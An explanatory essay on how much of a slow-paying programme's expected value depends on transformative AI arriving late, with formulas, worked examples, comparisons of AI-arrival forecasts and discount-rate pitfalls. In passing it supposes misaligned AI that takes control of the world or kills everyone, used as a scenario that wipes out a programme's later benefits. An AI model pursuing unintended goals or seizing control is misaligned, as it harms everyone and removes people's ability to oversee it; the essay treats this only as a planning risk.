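# How much of a long-horizon cause's value depends on transformative AI arriving late

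## The question and the calculation

Many programmes pay off slowly. A sea wall protects a coast for half a century. A child who takes deworming pills may earn more as an adult, decades later, and court reform can take a generation to change how people do business. To value such programmes, economists and charity evaluators estimate the benefit in each future year, use a discount rate to reduce the value of distant benefits, and add up the results. They assume that the programme will keep working for as long as its designers expect.

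If advanced AI transforms medicine, government and the economy in 2035, a programme may never produce the benefits expected in 2050, because the problem or the institutions running the programme no longer exist. Nobody knows when or whether this will happen, so a funder who pays for a forty-year programme may see it run in full or for only a few years. The question is therefore how much of the programme's expected value (the sum of its value in each possible future, weighted by that future's probability) comes from futures in which AI arrives late.

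The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, that it is a mistake to plan around the likeliest arrival date. He takes a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a prominent forecaster who expects AI to arrive soon, and sorts it by US presidential terms. As it stood in early 2026, the forecast implied a 28% chance of transformative AI in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. The next term is the likeliest, but 65% of the probability lies outside it, and a planner who prepares only for that term neither hedges against early arrival nor takes advantage of a late one. Planning around the likeliest date has a second problem for slow programmes. They produce many more years of benefit if AI arrives late than if it arrives early, so a fairly unlikely late arrival can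 account for most of their value.

### The formula

The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, popularised the term "transformative AI" in 2016. Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* defines it as AI that precipitates a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Ord's threshold is more useful for planning. It is the point at which AI could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend), or has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the pace of technological progress. Ord uses this threshold because plans that mature after it will probably be seriously disrupted. For valuing a programme, then, transformative AI means AI that changes the world so much that plans made for today's world stop working as intended.

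Each cause has its own cut-off date, T, the year when its way of producing benefits stops working because of AI. T can fall well after engineers build transformative AI, so even an exact arrival date for the AI would not settle it. In the comments on *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, a 2022 critique of the charity evaluator GiveWell, one reader said that the poorest countries might not feel much effect for years. The critique's author agreed that such a lag would weaken the case for heavier discounting. Another commenter expected the lag to be too short to matter much.

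The calculation takes four inputs. The benefit profile, b(t), is the benefit the programme would produce in year t if AI changed nothing. The discount rate, r, shrinks later years. The timeline distribution, p(T), gives a probability to each possible cut-off date, including "never". The value after arrival, A(T), is whatever part of the programme's value still comes after the cut-off, in today's terms; it can be zero, positive, or larger than the value the programme would have had without AI. The conditional value V(T), meaning the programme's total value if the cut-off date is T, is then

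V(T) = b(1)/(1 + r) + b(2)/(1 + r)² + … + b(T)/(1 + r)ᵀ + A(T)

In words: add up the discounted benefits as far as the cut-off, then add what survives it. The expected value averages this over the timeline distribution:

Expected value = sum, over every T, of p(T) × V(T)

A late-AI world is a possible future in which the cut-off falls after 2050, more than 24 years from now. That line is a convention, and a different year would give different shares. The late-world share is the part of the average that those futures contribute:

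Late-world share = (sum, over every T after 2050, of p(T) × V(T)) ÷ expected value

Expected value can also be calculated year by year. If a cause's benefits end when transformative AI arrives, its expected value is the sum of each year's discounted benefit multiplied by S(t), the probability that transformative AI has not yet arrived. The two methods give the same total. *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending* (Cook, 2022) uses the year-by-year version in a spending model. Neartermists are donors who focus on present problems such as poverty and animal welfare, and AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that roughly matches people across most tasks. Cook distinguishes fast projects, such as pain relief, whose effect ends within the year, from slow ones, such as schooling or animal welfare laws, which build up a stock of benefits that gradually shrinks. At every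 moment, the model multiplies the benefit by the probability that AGI has not arrived.

In Cook's trial run, the best fast projects did five times as much good as slow ones in their first year but only a quarter as much over the long run, before accounting for AI. When Cook moved the median date for AGI from 2040 to 2030 and changed nothing else, the optimal plan shifted money towards the fast projects. Cook offers the model as an illustration and warns that it is sensitive to its inputs, but its central step, multiplying by the probability of survival, does not depend on them.

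### A worked example

The example is a programme that produces one unit of benefit a year for 40 years, with no discounting. There is a 40% chance that AI ends its usefulness after 5 years, a 30% chance after 20 years, and a 30% chance that this happens only after the programme has finished. The table shows the benefits in each scenario twice, first assuming that none of the remaining benefits survive the cut-off, then that a quarter do.

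| Cut-off | Probability | Value, nothing survives | Contribution | Share | Value, a quarter survives | Contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 5 years | 40% | 5 | 2 | 10% | 13.75 | 5.5 | 22% |
| After 20 years | 30% | 20 | 6 | 30% | 25 | 7.5 | 30% |
| After the programme ends | 30% | 40 | 12 | 60% | 40 | 12 | 48% |
| All worlds | 100% | | 20 | 100% | | 25 | 100% |

If no value survives the arrival of transformative AI, the expected value is 20 units. A valuation ignoring AI would give 40, so the retained value, the ratio of the two, is 50%. The late-arrival scenario has a 30% probability but contributes 60% of the expected value. Summing year by year also gives 20: the first five years at full probability give 5, the next fifteen at 60% give 9, and the last twenty at 30% give 6.

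Using only the likeliest date, year 5, gives the programme a value of 5 units, a quarter of its expected value of 20. The median date, year 20, gives the correct value, but only by luck. If 15 points of probability moved from year 20 to year 5, the median would drop to year 5 and give a value of 5, while the expected value would fall only to 17.75. Using the average date overstates the value. If the late cut-off comes in year 60, the average is year 26, which gives 26 units. Moving the late cut-off to year 100 raises the average to year 38, although the expected value stays the same because the programme ends by year 40.

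*GiveWell misuses discount rates*, a companion piece to the 2022 critique of GiveWell's timelines, makes the general point using discount rates instead of arrival dates. When value does not change linearly with an uncertain quantity, the value at one's best guess differs from the average value over all one's guesses. The solution in both cases is to calculate the value for each possible rate or date and average the results.

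### Late worlds and late years

The 60% includes the benefits the programme produces during its first twenty years in the late world, which it also produces in the 20-year world. The share of expected value that arrives in the distant future is therefore smaller. Benefits received after year 20 are worth 20 units at 30% probability, which gives 6 expected units, or 30% of the total. The late-year share is the part of expected value that comes from benefits received after 2050 (year 24), which is 4.8 units, or 24%.

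The late-world share matters to someone deciding how far to rely on a forecast. A share of 60% makes the case for the programme depend heavily on AI coming late, so a funder who comes to doubt that should reconsider the programme. Halving the probability of the late world and moving the difference to the 5-year world lowers the expected value from 20 to 14.75. The share also matters for design, because if most of the value lies in late-AI worlds, the programme should suit the conditions in those worlds.

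Someone deciding how long the programme should last needs the late-year share. A cheaper version that delivered the same benefits but wore out in 2050 would still be worth 15.2 of the 20 units, because it would lose only the 24% that comes from later years. If it costs less than 76% of the full version, it does more good per pound. A planner who used the 60% figure instead would badly overpay for durability.

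The late-world share can also jump when a cut-off date moves past 2050. If the cut-off for this cause comes three years after AI arrives, the two early cut-offs move to years 8 and 23, the expected value rises to 22.1, and the late-world share falls to 54%. With a lag of five years, the middle cut-off moves to year 25, which is 2051, so that whole world now counts as late. The late-world share rises to 83%, though the programme has barely changed, while the late-year share hardly moves, at 22%. It is therefore safest to read a late-world share alongside the dates on either side of 2050.

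Benefits that outlast the cut-off also move the two shares in opposite directions. If a quarter of benefits survive, the late-world share falls from 60% to 48%, because the early-AI worlds contribute more value. The late-year share rises from 24% to about 30%, because some benefits now reach people after 2050 even where AI came early. If all benefits survived, the late world's share would equal its 30% probability, and 40% of the value would fall after 2050.

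The retained value is more useful than either share for choosing between programmes. A fast programme that delivers all its benefits this year loses nothing to AI, so to come out ahead, the slow programme in the example must look more than twice as good before any adjustment for AI. That factor of two is its break-even multiple. A donor can't use these figures alone to decide whether to fund work on AI instead, because a programme can keep all its value and still do less good than the best AI safety work. That decision also requires an estimate of what the AI work achieves.

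### What survives the arrival of AI

Many people who want to move resources towards AI think almost every other cause will produce close to no value after transformative AI arrives. They have three quite different futures in mind.

In the hopeful scenario, aligned AI, which does what people intend, solves the problem. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, argues that most people underestimate how radical the upside of powerful AI could be. If AI eradicates malaria, a malaria charity's value after transformative AI arrives is zero, even though the world has gone well, because the calculation counts only the difference the charity makes.

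The main objection is that a remedy, once invented, must still be made cheaply and delivered to the people who need it. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) finds AI most promising against burdens such as tropical disease and poor harvests, through faster drug discovery, better crop breeding and improved weather forecasts. But new diagnostics still need trained health workers and working supply chains, which many poor countries lack. Law and culture can also block a technical solution. Aligned AI also would not necessarily share a given campaigner's goals. For example, an AI that follows people's current shopping preferences might make factory farming more efficient and leave more animals in it.

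In the formula, slow delivery postpones the cut-off date, whereas a problem that AI never solves leaves A(T) above zero. Defenders of slow causes sometimes point out that even five years of gains are worth having, which is true, but the sum already includes gains made before the cut-off, so they give no reason to raise A(T). People also disagree about how long delivery would take. With cultivated meat, sceptics point to the years needed to build factories and make them competitive. Others answer that AI would design better processes and that a much richer world could build many plants in parallel, perhaps within a couple of years. If they are right, the remaining questions are whether people will eat the product and whether governments will allow it.

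If misaligned AI kills everyone or takes permanent control, no other programme matters afterwards. The risk of such a catastrophe reduces the expected value of benefits after arrival in proportion to its probability. In the example, a quarter of the remaining benefits was worth 5 units. A 10% chance of catastrophe at the cut-off reduces that to 4.5 units, and the programme's total value from 25 to 24.5. A 90% chance reduces the total to 20.5, and even certain catastrophe leaves the 20 units that come before the cut-off. People disagree mainly about the probability. Those who think extinction is the most likely result of building superhuman AI can reasonably set A(T) close to zero, but they still have to count the benefits from the years before AI arrives. In bad futures that stop short of extinction, such as a permanent dictatorship or a vast expansion of factory farming, earlier work against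 those outcomes could be worth more than it would have been without AI.

In the remaining scenario, AI neither saves nor destroys the world, but it changes prices, laws and institutions so much that today's efforts to shape the future no longer have any effect. On this view, it is best to save money and wait until conditions settle. Defenders of present work reply that some knowledge will keep its value, such as what makes an animal suffer, and that a field loses its experts if it stops work. They also point out that the same uncertainty would undermine a good deal of current work on AI.

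If AI is as likely to help a programme as to hinder it, whether the programme keeps its expected value depends on what the uncertainty is about. If AI might strengthen or weaken the programme's normal effect, the average effect can stay the same. If AI breaks the link between the programme and its effect, so that the results are as likely to be harmful as helpful, the average is zero. Corporate pledges and regulations seem exposed to the second kind of disruption, while a person's improved health looks closer to the first. A reasonable default is therefore to count no benefit after the cut-off unless someone can explain how it would persist.

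Transformative AI's arrival sometimes makes a programme more valuable. Controls on the ingredients for biological weapons do a modest amount of good while few people know how to make such weapons. If AI spreads that knowledge, getting the ingredients becomes the main obstacle, and the controls matter far more than they did before. Readers of the 2022 critique of GiveWell suggested that saving lives may also become more valuable, because someone who survives into a world with better medicine may gain more years than today's life tables predict, although extra income may matter less to a person whom AI has made rich.

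All three futures depend on the idea that everything must pass through a single event. In 1951 Bertrand Russell predicted that before the end of the century humanity would destroy itself, relapse into barbarism or unite under one world government, unless something quite unforeseeable occurred. Nuclear weapons transformed strategy, but conventional armies and treaties still mattered. AI may be more disruptive than nuclear weapons, and it has already advanced quickly. But if its effects spread unevenly over decades, causes will reach their cut-offs at very different times, and some will never reach one.

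### Late worlds are different worlds

So far the example has used the same yearly benefit in every world and changed only how long it lasts. But the yearly benefit is probably correlated with the arrival date, so extending an estimate made for today's world to 2066 doesn't give the conditional value for a late-AI world.

Ord gives the simplest reason, that the longer AI takes to arrive, the more the world will have changed by then. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research. If that happens by the end of 2027, governments and most industries will have adopted little AI, and capabilities will probably jump quickly. If it happens by the end of 2035, AI at today's level or above will have had about a decade to spread through the economy. If it happens by 2045, AI will probably be part of ordinary life,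 progress afterward will probably be slower, and China will be about as likely as the United States to lead.

These differences affect both parts of V(T). Ordinary growth and moderately capable AI may shrink the problem before the cut-off, so each later year of the programme would achieve less. A slower transition may leave more time for the programme's effects to carry over, which would raise A(T). The cause of the delay also matters. If AI comes late because a war wrecked the industry that makes its chips, a programme that needs peace and stable government may do badly in the worlds that were expected to give it the most time.

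Suppose that in the example's late world the problem eases by itself, halving the benefits after year 20. The late world is then worth 30 units instead of 40, the programme's expected value falls from 20 to 17, and the late world's share of that value falls from 60% to 53%. If the problem instead worsens and the benefits after year 20 rise by half, the late world is worth 50 units, the expected value rises to 23, and the late world's share rises to 65%.

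Value also doesn't have to rise or fall steadily with the arrival date. Researchers at Forethought estimate that, if humanity avoids an AI takeover, the future is worth 30–50% more when the milestone comes in 2035 than when it comes in 2027, and 55–90% more than when it comes in 2045. In their model, early arrival carries more risk of a few people seizing power, and late arrival gives authoritarian states more influence. They call the work a rough research note, and the figures depend on contestable judgements about both risks. An evaluator can use the same method for a sea wall or a school, estimating the programme's value in the world each arrival date implies before taking the average.

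## Arrival forecasts, their shape and the discount rate

The worked example used invented probabilities. Real forecasts of AI's arrival differ so widely that the choice between them can matter more than any detail of the programme. Every case below therefore uses the same three forecasts, one short, one broad and one late. Each forecast is for its own milestone, not for the date when a particular programme would be cut off. For now, we assume that the cut-off comes with the milestone. A programme that would keep working for three years afterwards has the same curve, shifted three years later. Years count from the end of 2026, so 2050 is year 24.

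### Three forecasts

The short forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's research group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and so able to automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. They expect a narrower milestone in 2027, an automated AI researcher that a company would rather have than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

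Lifland and colleagues changed their minds mainly because of a report by METR, which evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for some 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such an acceleration by November 2026 was under 4% in the most aggressive version of their own model. Most of their simpler extrapolations, based on recent trends in research skill, reported productivity or the share of research tasks that AI performs, put the arrival of the automated researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

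Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR measured progress in AI research only. Going from an automated AI researcher to AI that beats experts in every field may require data from outside AI research, which takes time to collect, and METR's figures don't cover that step. Tadepalli also doubts the size of AI's contribution. An OpenAI survey asked researchers how much computing power or how many colleagues they would give up to keep the newest models. Their answers imply that AI speeds up their labour about 1.3 times, while Tadepalli's earlier calculation in support of METR had assumed 7 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks an automated researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and warns against any plan that fails if the crucial events come later than that.

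The update concentrates on 2027 and 2028, but a slow programme depends on what happens if those years pass without such AI. One way to fill in the rest is to take the midpoint, a 50% chance by the end of 2027, and spread the other 50% in the proportions of Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast. That forecast put 72% of the probability after January 2029, 37% after January 2033, 24% after January 2037 and about 10% after 2050. Interpolation gives roughly 81% after the end of 2027. Scaling the later figures by 50/81 leaves a 44% chance that the milestone has not come by the end of 2028, 23% by the end of 2032, 15% by the end of 2036 and 6% by the end of 2050. The last 6% counts as "never", which for a fifty-year programme is worth the same as an arrival in 2120.

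That 6% is an assumption, but it changes fairly little across the forecasters' own range. Starting from 35% or 65% instead of 50% moves it only to 8% or 4%. The condition about slowdowns matters more. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause followed by an international agreement, and if governments had a one-in-ten chance of delaying the milestone until after 2050, the 6% would rise to about 16%.

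The broad forecast is Ord's own. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives a median of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, runs from 3 years to 100. Three figures don't make a curve, but a simple one passes through them. Suppose that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a wider spread above the median than below it. A tenth of a normal distribution lies more than 1.28 spreads below its middle, so the lower spread is ln(12/3) ÷ 1.28, or 1.08, and the upper one is ln(100/12) ÷ 1.28, or 1.65. The survival probability is then

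S(t) = 1 − Φ(ln(t/12) ÷ s), with s = 1.08 up to year 12 and s = 1.65 after it

where Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given point. The curve gives a 21% chance of arrival within five years, which agrees with the "1 in 5" that Ord mentions when discussing whether to write another book. The join at year 12 is crude. The hazard rate drops there from about 6% a year to 4% for no reason except the change of spread, so a result that turns on exactly when a benefit falls around 2038 deserves little trust.

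The late forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events). The milestone is a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also give 80%, with a median date of 2047.

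Those medians assume arrival this century, but S(t) must also include the chance that it comes after 2100 or never. Multiplying each expert probability by 80% gives a 20% chance of arrival by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100. Including the remaining 20% moves the median from 2050 to about 2057. Multiplying one median answer by another only approximates what a typical panellist believes. The superforecasters reach 40% three years earlier than the experts. The late forecast uses the expert figures, with the probability spread evenly between the stated dates.

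| | Short | Broad | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Could take over if misaligned; doubles the pace of progress | Beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at limited cost |
| Median | End of 2027 | 2038 | About 2057 |
| Not arrived by end of 2031 (year 5) | 28% | 79% | 92% |
| By end of 2036 (year 10) | 15% | 57% | 85% |
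| By end of 2050 (year 24) | 6% | 34% | 60% |
| By end of 2076 (year 50) | 6% | 19% | 34% |
| By end of 2126 (year 100) | 6% | 10% | 20% |

The late-AI world is thus ten times as likely on the late forecast as on the short one. The difference in milestones doesn't explain the gap. The panel's milestone, beating the 90th percentile, is easier than beating top experts, so on skill alone it should come first, although its conditions about cost, commercial availability and general agreement would delay it somewhat.

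The late forecast may be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, though AI experts did too. For example, the panel's median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. METR credited an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model with 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. The panel and Ord also gave their forecasts months before METR's report on Anthropic, so neither could take it into account. But a run of missed eighteen-month forecasts is weaker evidence about 2050, when the answer may depend on the last few occupations, on cost, or on events that stop development altogether.

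A funder who can't choose among the three forecasts could mix them, as Ord suggests doing with the forecasts of several experts. Equal weights give a 33% chance that the milestone will not have arrived by 2050, 20% by 2076 and 12% by 2126. These figures are nearly the same as Ord's, although the mixture gives a much higher probability of arrival in the next five years.

### Why the median is not enough

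People usually quote a forecast by its median, and a natural shortcut is to convert the median into a constant hazard rate. With a median of 12 years, the hazard is 5.6% a year, because a 94.4% chance of no arrival in each year compounds to 50% over twelve years. Ord's curve has the same median but a very different tail from the one a constant hazard produces.

| Chance that AI has not arrived | Constant hazard, median 12 years | Curve fitted to Ord |
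|---|---|---|
| After 12 years | 50% | 50% |
| After 24 years | 25% | 34% |
| After 50 years | 6% | 19% |
| After 100 years | 0.3% | 10% |

The choice between a constant hazard and Ord's curve makes little difference for a programme that pays off within a decade. But suppose a programme produces one unit a year for fifty years, with no discounting and nothing surviving the cut-off. Its expected value is 15.9 units under the constant hazard and 20.1 under Ord's curve. About three quarters of that gap comes from after 2050, when the programme's expected value is 3.3 units under the constant hazard and 6.5 under Ord's curve. The late-world share is 58% under the constant hazard and 73% under Ord's curve.

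The two curves also imply different forecasts in 2050 if transformative AI still has not arrived. Under a constant hazard, the wait so far does not change the expected remaining wait, and the median is still another 12 years away. Under Ord's curve, the median would be another 35 years away, since 24 years without transformative AI would be good evidence that it is hard to build. Lengthening the forecast in this way seems more reasonable, and it matches how forecasters shorten theirs when progress is faster than they expected.

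The fifty-year programme is worth 5.9 units on the short forecast and 30.6 on the late one. Its late-world share is 84% on the late forecast and still 52% on the short one. The 6% chance of late arrival on the short forecast accounts for about half of the value because late worlds deliver fifty units each, while a typical world delivers one or two. The programme's value therefore depends heavily on the part of the forecast that the forecasters had least reason to think about. Halving the 6% to 3% lowers the expected value only from 5.9 to 4.9, but it lowers the late-world share from 52% to 31%. Anyone who reports a late-world share on a short forecast should also report the tail probability behind it.

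### What goes into a discount rate

The calculation so far leaves out discounting. Economists combine several considerations into a single discount rate, and AI affects some of them much more than others.

Pure time preference is a preference for benefits now over equal benefits later simply because they come sooner. Many economists include it in the discount rate because people behave this way with their own money. The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey, who worked out the standard theory of saving in 1928, thought it indefensible when applied to other people's welfare, and many philosophers agree. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change, written for the British government, set it at just 0.1% a year, and only to account for the chance that humanity will not survive. This makes it a small hazard rate, equivalent to about a 10% chance of extinction over a century.

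Rising incomes give a second reason to discount. An extra £100 does less for a rich person than for a poor one, so if people will be richer in 2050, extra income in 2050 does less good than the same income today. Suppose that a pound does half as much good to someone with twice the income. If incomes grow by 2% a year they double in 35 years, and a pound received then does half the good of a pound now, which is the same as discounting at 2% a year. More generally, the Ramsey formula is

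r = δ + η × g

where δ is pure time preference, g is the yearly growth of income, and η measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. In the example η is 1. If η were 2, a pound would do only a quarter as much good to someone twice as rich, and the same growth would justify a rate of 4%.

The growth part of the discount rate applies to extra income and to things that people could buy with it. A life saved in 2050 does not count for less just because the person saved is richer, so an evaluator who measures benefits in lives or in years of healthy life should leave the growth part out. Where it does apply, g should be the growth rate of the beneficiaries' own incomes, because growth in average world income is a poor guide to income growth for a farmer in a country that grows slowly.

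The remaining part of the discount rate reflects the chance that the benefits never come. A government may cancel the programme, a war may destroy it, or someone may solve the problem another way. Many evaluators add a percentage point or two for these risks. GiveWell's 4% rate for deworming, for example, combines allowances for uncertainty and rising incomes.

### Counting AI twice

The arrival of AI is part of the chance that the benefits never come, and a constant yearly hazard has exactly the same effect as raising the discount rate. With a 2% discount rate and a 5.6% hazard, the expected present value of a yearly benefit is multiplied each year by 0.944 ÷ 1.02, or 0.925. Discounting at 8.1% a year and ignoring AI gives the same answer. An evaluator can therefore include a constant hazard in either the discount rate or the timeline distribution.

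Counting the hazard in both the discount rate and the survival probability greatly undervalues the benefit. Under the constant hazard, a benefit due at year 24 has a 25% chance of arriving. An evaluator who discounts at 8.1%, which already includes the hazard, and then multiplies by the survival probability applies that 25% twice and values the benefit at a quarter of its worth. The same mistake removes half the value at year 12 and more than nine tenths at year 50, so the error is largest for the long-horizon programmes the calculation is meant to assess.

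The error is easy to make because published rates seldom come with an explanation of what their allowance for uncertainty covers. Two percentage points for "something going wrong" might or might not include AI. Rates taken from bond markets have the same problem, since investors' guesses about AI have already affected the price by some unknown amount. The safe procedure is to split the rate into its parts, remove any part that represents AI, keep the allowance for risks such as war and cancelled budgets, and account for AI only in the timeline distribution. Keeping AI out of the rate also avoids the problem in the previous comparison, because a single rate can represent only a constant hazard, and none of the three forecasts has one.

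### An uncertain hazard

The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1998 that someone who is unsure of the right discount rate should discount the distant future at close to the lowest rate that might be right. His argument was about interest rates, but it also applies to hazard rates, and two possible rates are enough to make it work.

Suppose there are two possible worlds, each with a 50% probability. In the fast one, AI has a 12% chance of arriving in any year that it has not arrived already. In the slow one, the chance is 2%. The average hazard is 7%, and it is tempting to use that. But the probability that AI has not arrived by year t is the average of the two survival probabilities:

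S(t) = ½ × 0.88ᵗ + ½ × 0.98ᵗ

| Years from now | Survival, fast world | Survival, slow world | Average survival | Part of the average from the slow world | Hazard in the following year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 7.0% |
| 12 | 22% | 78% | 50% | 78% | 4.2% |
| 24 | 5% | 62% | 33% | 93% | 2.7% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 36% | 18% | 99.5% | 2.0% |

The hazard is constant within each world, but the average across worlds falls from 7% towards 2% as a slow world becomes more likely. After 24 years, AI would almost certainly have arrived in a fast world, so if it has not arrived, the world is very probably slow and the hazard is close to 2%. With a 2% discount rate added, the total effective rate falls from nearly 10% a year to about 4%. Holding the hazard at its initial average of 7% would put the probability that AI has not arrived at 18% after 24 years and 3% after 50. The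 correct figures are 33% and 18%, so this shortcut undervalues a benefit in 2076 by a factor of seven.

An equal mix of these two hazards also comes close to Ord's forecast. Its median is 12 years, and the probability that transformative AI has not arrived is 33% at year 24 and 18% at year 50, against 34% and 19% on Ord's curve. Even odds between a world where AI is close and one where it is much harder than it looks are therefore enough to produce the long tail.

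Two conditions apply. First, the uncertainty has to be about a lasting fact, namely whether we live in a fast or a slow world. If a coin toss decided each January whether the year's hazard would be 12% or 2%, nobody could learn anything from AI's absence, the chance of getting through each year without AI would always be 93%, and the constant 7% would be right. Most disagreement about AI seems to meet this condition, because it is about whether current methods are enough or some bottleneck will hold up progress for decades. Second, the slow hazard has to be possible, so someone who is certain that AI will arrive by 2035 has no slow world to include in the average.

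The economist Christian Gollier pointed out that if one averages what an investment will grow to, instead of what a future payment is worth today, as Weitzman did, the effective interest rate rises over time towards the highest possible rate. Economists have argued about how to reconcile this with Weitzman's result. The puzzle does not arise for hazards, because S(t) is an ordinary probability and can only be computed by averaging over the possible worlds.

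### Growth in early and late worlds

The growth part of the discount rate also depends on when AI arrives, and here the timing changes how much the benefits themselves are worth. If transformative AI makes people much richer, extra income they receive afterwards does much less good.

Suppose incomes grow by 2% a year until AI arrives and 8% a year afterwards, with η equal to 1 and no pure time preference. If AI arrives in year 5, recipients are 4.8 times as rich by 2050, and a pound given to them then does 21% as much good as a pound now. If AI arrives after 2050, they are only 1.6 times as rich by 2050, and the pound does 62% as much good.

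If the two worlds are equally likely and a programme's income benefits stop when AI arrives, its benefit in 2050 exists only in the late world, so the right weight on it is 50% × 62%, or 31%. An evaluator who instead discounts at the average of the two worlds' growth rates, about 4.4% a year, and then multiplies by the 50% survival probability gets 18%. This is too low because the average rate includes the early world's boom, and the benefit doesn't exist in that world. The evaluator should discount within each world at that world's own rate and then average the results, as the formula does with V(T).

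The correction has the opposite effect on value after arrival. If the programme's income gains would survive AI, they are worth 21% per pound in the early-AI world, a third of what they would be worth at the old growth rate. A programme can therefore keep raising incomes for decades after AI arrives and still lose most of its value. This holds only if growth reaches the people the programme serves. If a few countries or owners take most of the gains from AI, g stays low for everyone else, and extra income for poor people remains nearly as valuable as before.

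Health benefits have no growth part, but they still vary between worlds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow, compared with about 2.5 million in 2023. A programme against these diseases would therefore have fewer deaths to prevent in the rapid world. The decline in deaths belongs in each world's benefit profile, b(t). Also raising the discount rate because AI will have dealt with disease would count the decline twice.

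## A book that takes five years to matter

In the simplest benefit profile, the programme delivers nothing for some years and then all its value at once. If no value survives the cut-off, the programme's expected value is the full amount multiplied by S(t) for the year of the payoff.

After writing *The Precipice*, which is about the largest risks to humanity's future, Ord thought AI was too close for another book to be worth writing. Ord estimates that it takes about five years to plan a book, get a contract, write it, have it published and then wait a year or more for it to have much effect. But Ord gives only a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have if AI changed nothing. Ord now thinks the objection that AI was too close was weaker than it seemed.

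The curve fitted to Ord's forecast gives a survival probability of 79%. The table extends the calculation to longer delays and to the other two forecasts. The figure in brackets is the break-even multiple against an alternative with immediate benefits, calculated as 1 divided by the survival probability.

| Delay before the payoff | Short forecast | Broad forecast | Late forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
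| 5 years | 28% (3.6) | 79% (1.3) | 92% (1.1) |
| 10 years | 15% (6.7) | 57% (1.8) | 85% (1.2) |
| 20 years | 9% (11) | 38% (2.6) | 67% (1.5) |

On the short forecast, the book keeps little more than a quarter of its value, because there is a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives before the end of 2027, when the author would still be writing. If the author could make the same case in a series of essays that took effect within two years, the chance of being in time would rise from 28% to 44% on the short forecast and from 79% to 95% on the broad one. To justify the wait, the book would have to do 1.6 times as much good as the essays on the short forecast, but only 1.2 times as much on the broad one.

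The late-world share is a poor guide to this kind of project. On the broad forecast, worlds where the cut-off falls after 2050 contribute 43% of the book's expected value, but the book does all its good in 2031, so its late-year share is zero. Its expected value depends on the chance of reaching 2031 before the cut-off, so the author has no reason to care whether AI arrives in 2045 or 2055.

Ord's 80% depends on two simplifications, one of which is that all the book's value comes in year 5. Ord still meets people who work on catastrophic risks because they read *The Precipice*, so a successful book evidently keeps having effects. If a book's influence were spread evenly over the ten years starting in year 5, the book would keep about 60% of its value on the broad forecast.

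The other simplification is that the book stays useful until the milestone. Mowshowitz distinguishes the date when an AI system has a given capability from the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. If that point came a year before the milestone, the milestone would have to be at least six years away for a book about AI risk to be in time, and the chance of that would drop to 74%.

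### How much better a slow project must be

Some donors to animal charities now favour whatever produces results soonest, because they expect transformative AI within a few years. One reply is that few people put the chance of the world staying broadly the same for ten years below 10%, and that even at 10% a slow option worth more than five times a fast one is still the better choice. But if the fast option delivers its full value, the slow one must be worth ten times as much to match it, because a 10% chance of five units is worth only half a unit.

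Five times the value would be enough if the fast option had only a 50% chance of delivering, or if the chance of an unchanged world were 20%. It would also be enough if the slow option kept a ninth of its value in worlds that AI transforms, because those worlds would then add the missing half a unit of expected value.

The conclusion is more robust than the arithmetic behind it. On the short forecast, the break-even multiple for a ten-year delay is 6.7, so a multiple of five still falls short against an immediate payoff. But few projects pay off immediately. Against a project that takes two years, the break-even multiple is the ratio of the two survival probabilities, which is about 3 on the short forecast and 1.7 on the broad one. The figure of 3 doesn't depend on the chance that AI arrives in 2027, the most disputed part of the short forecast, because an arrival that year would defeat both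 projects.

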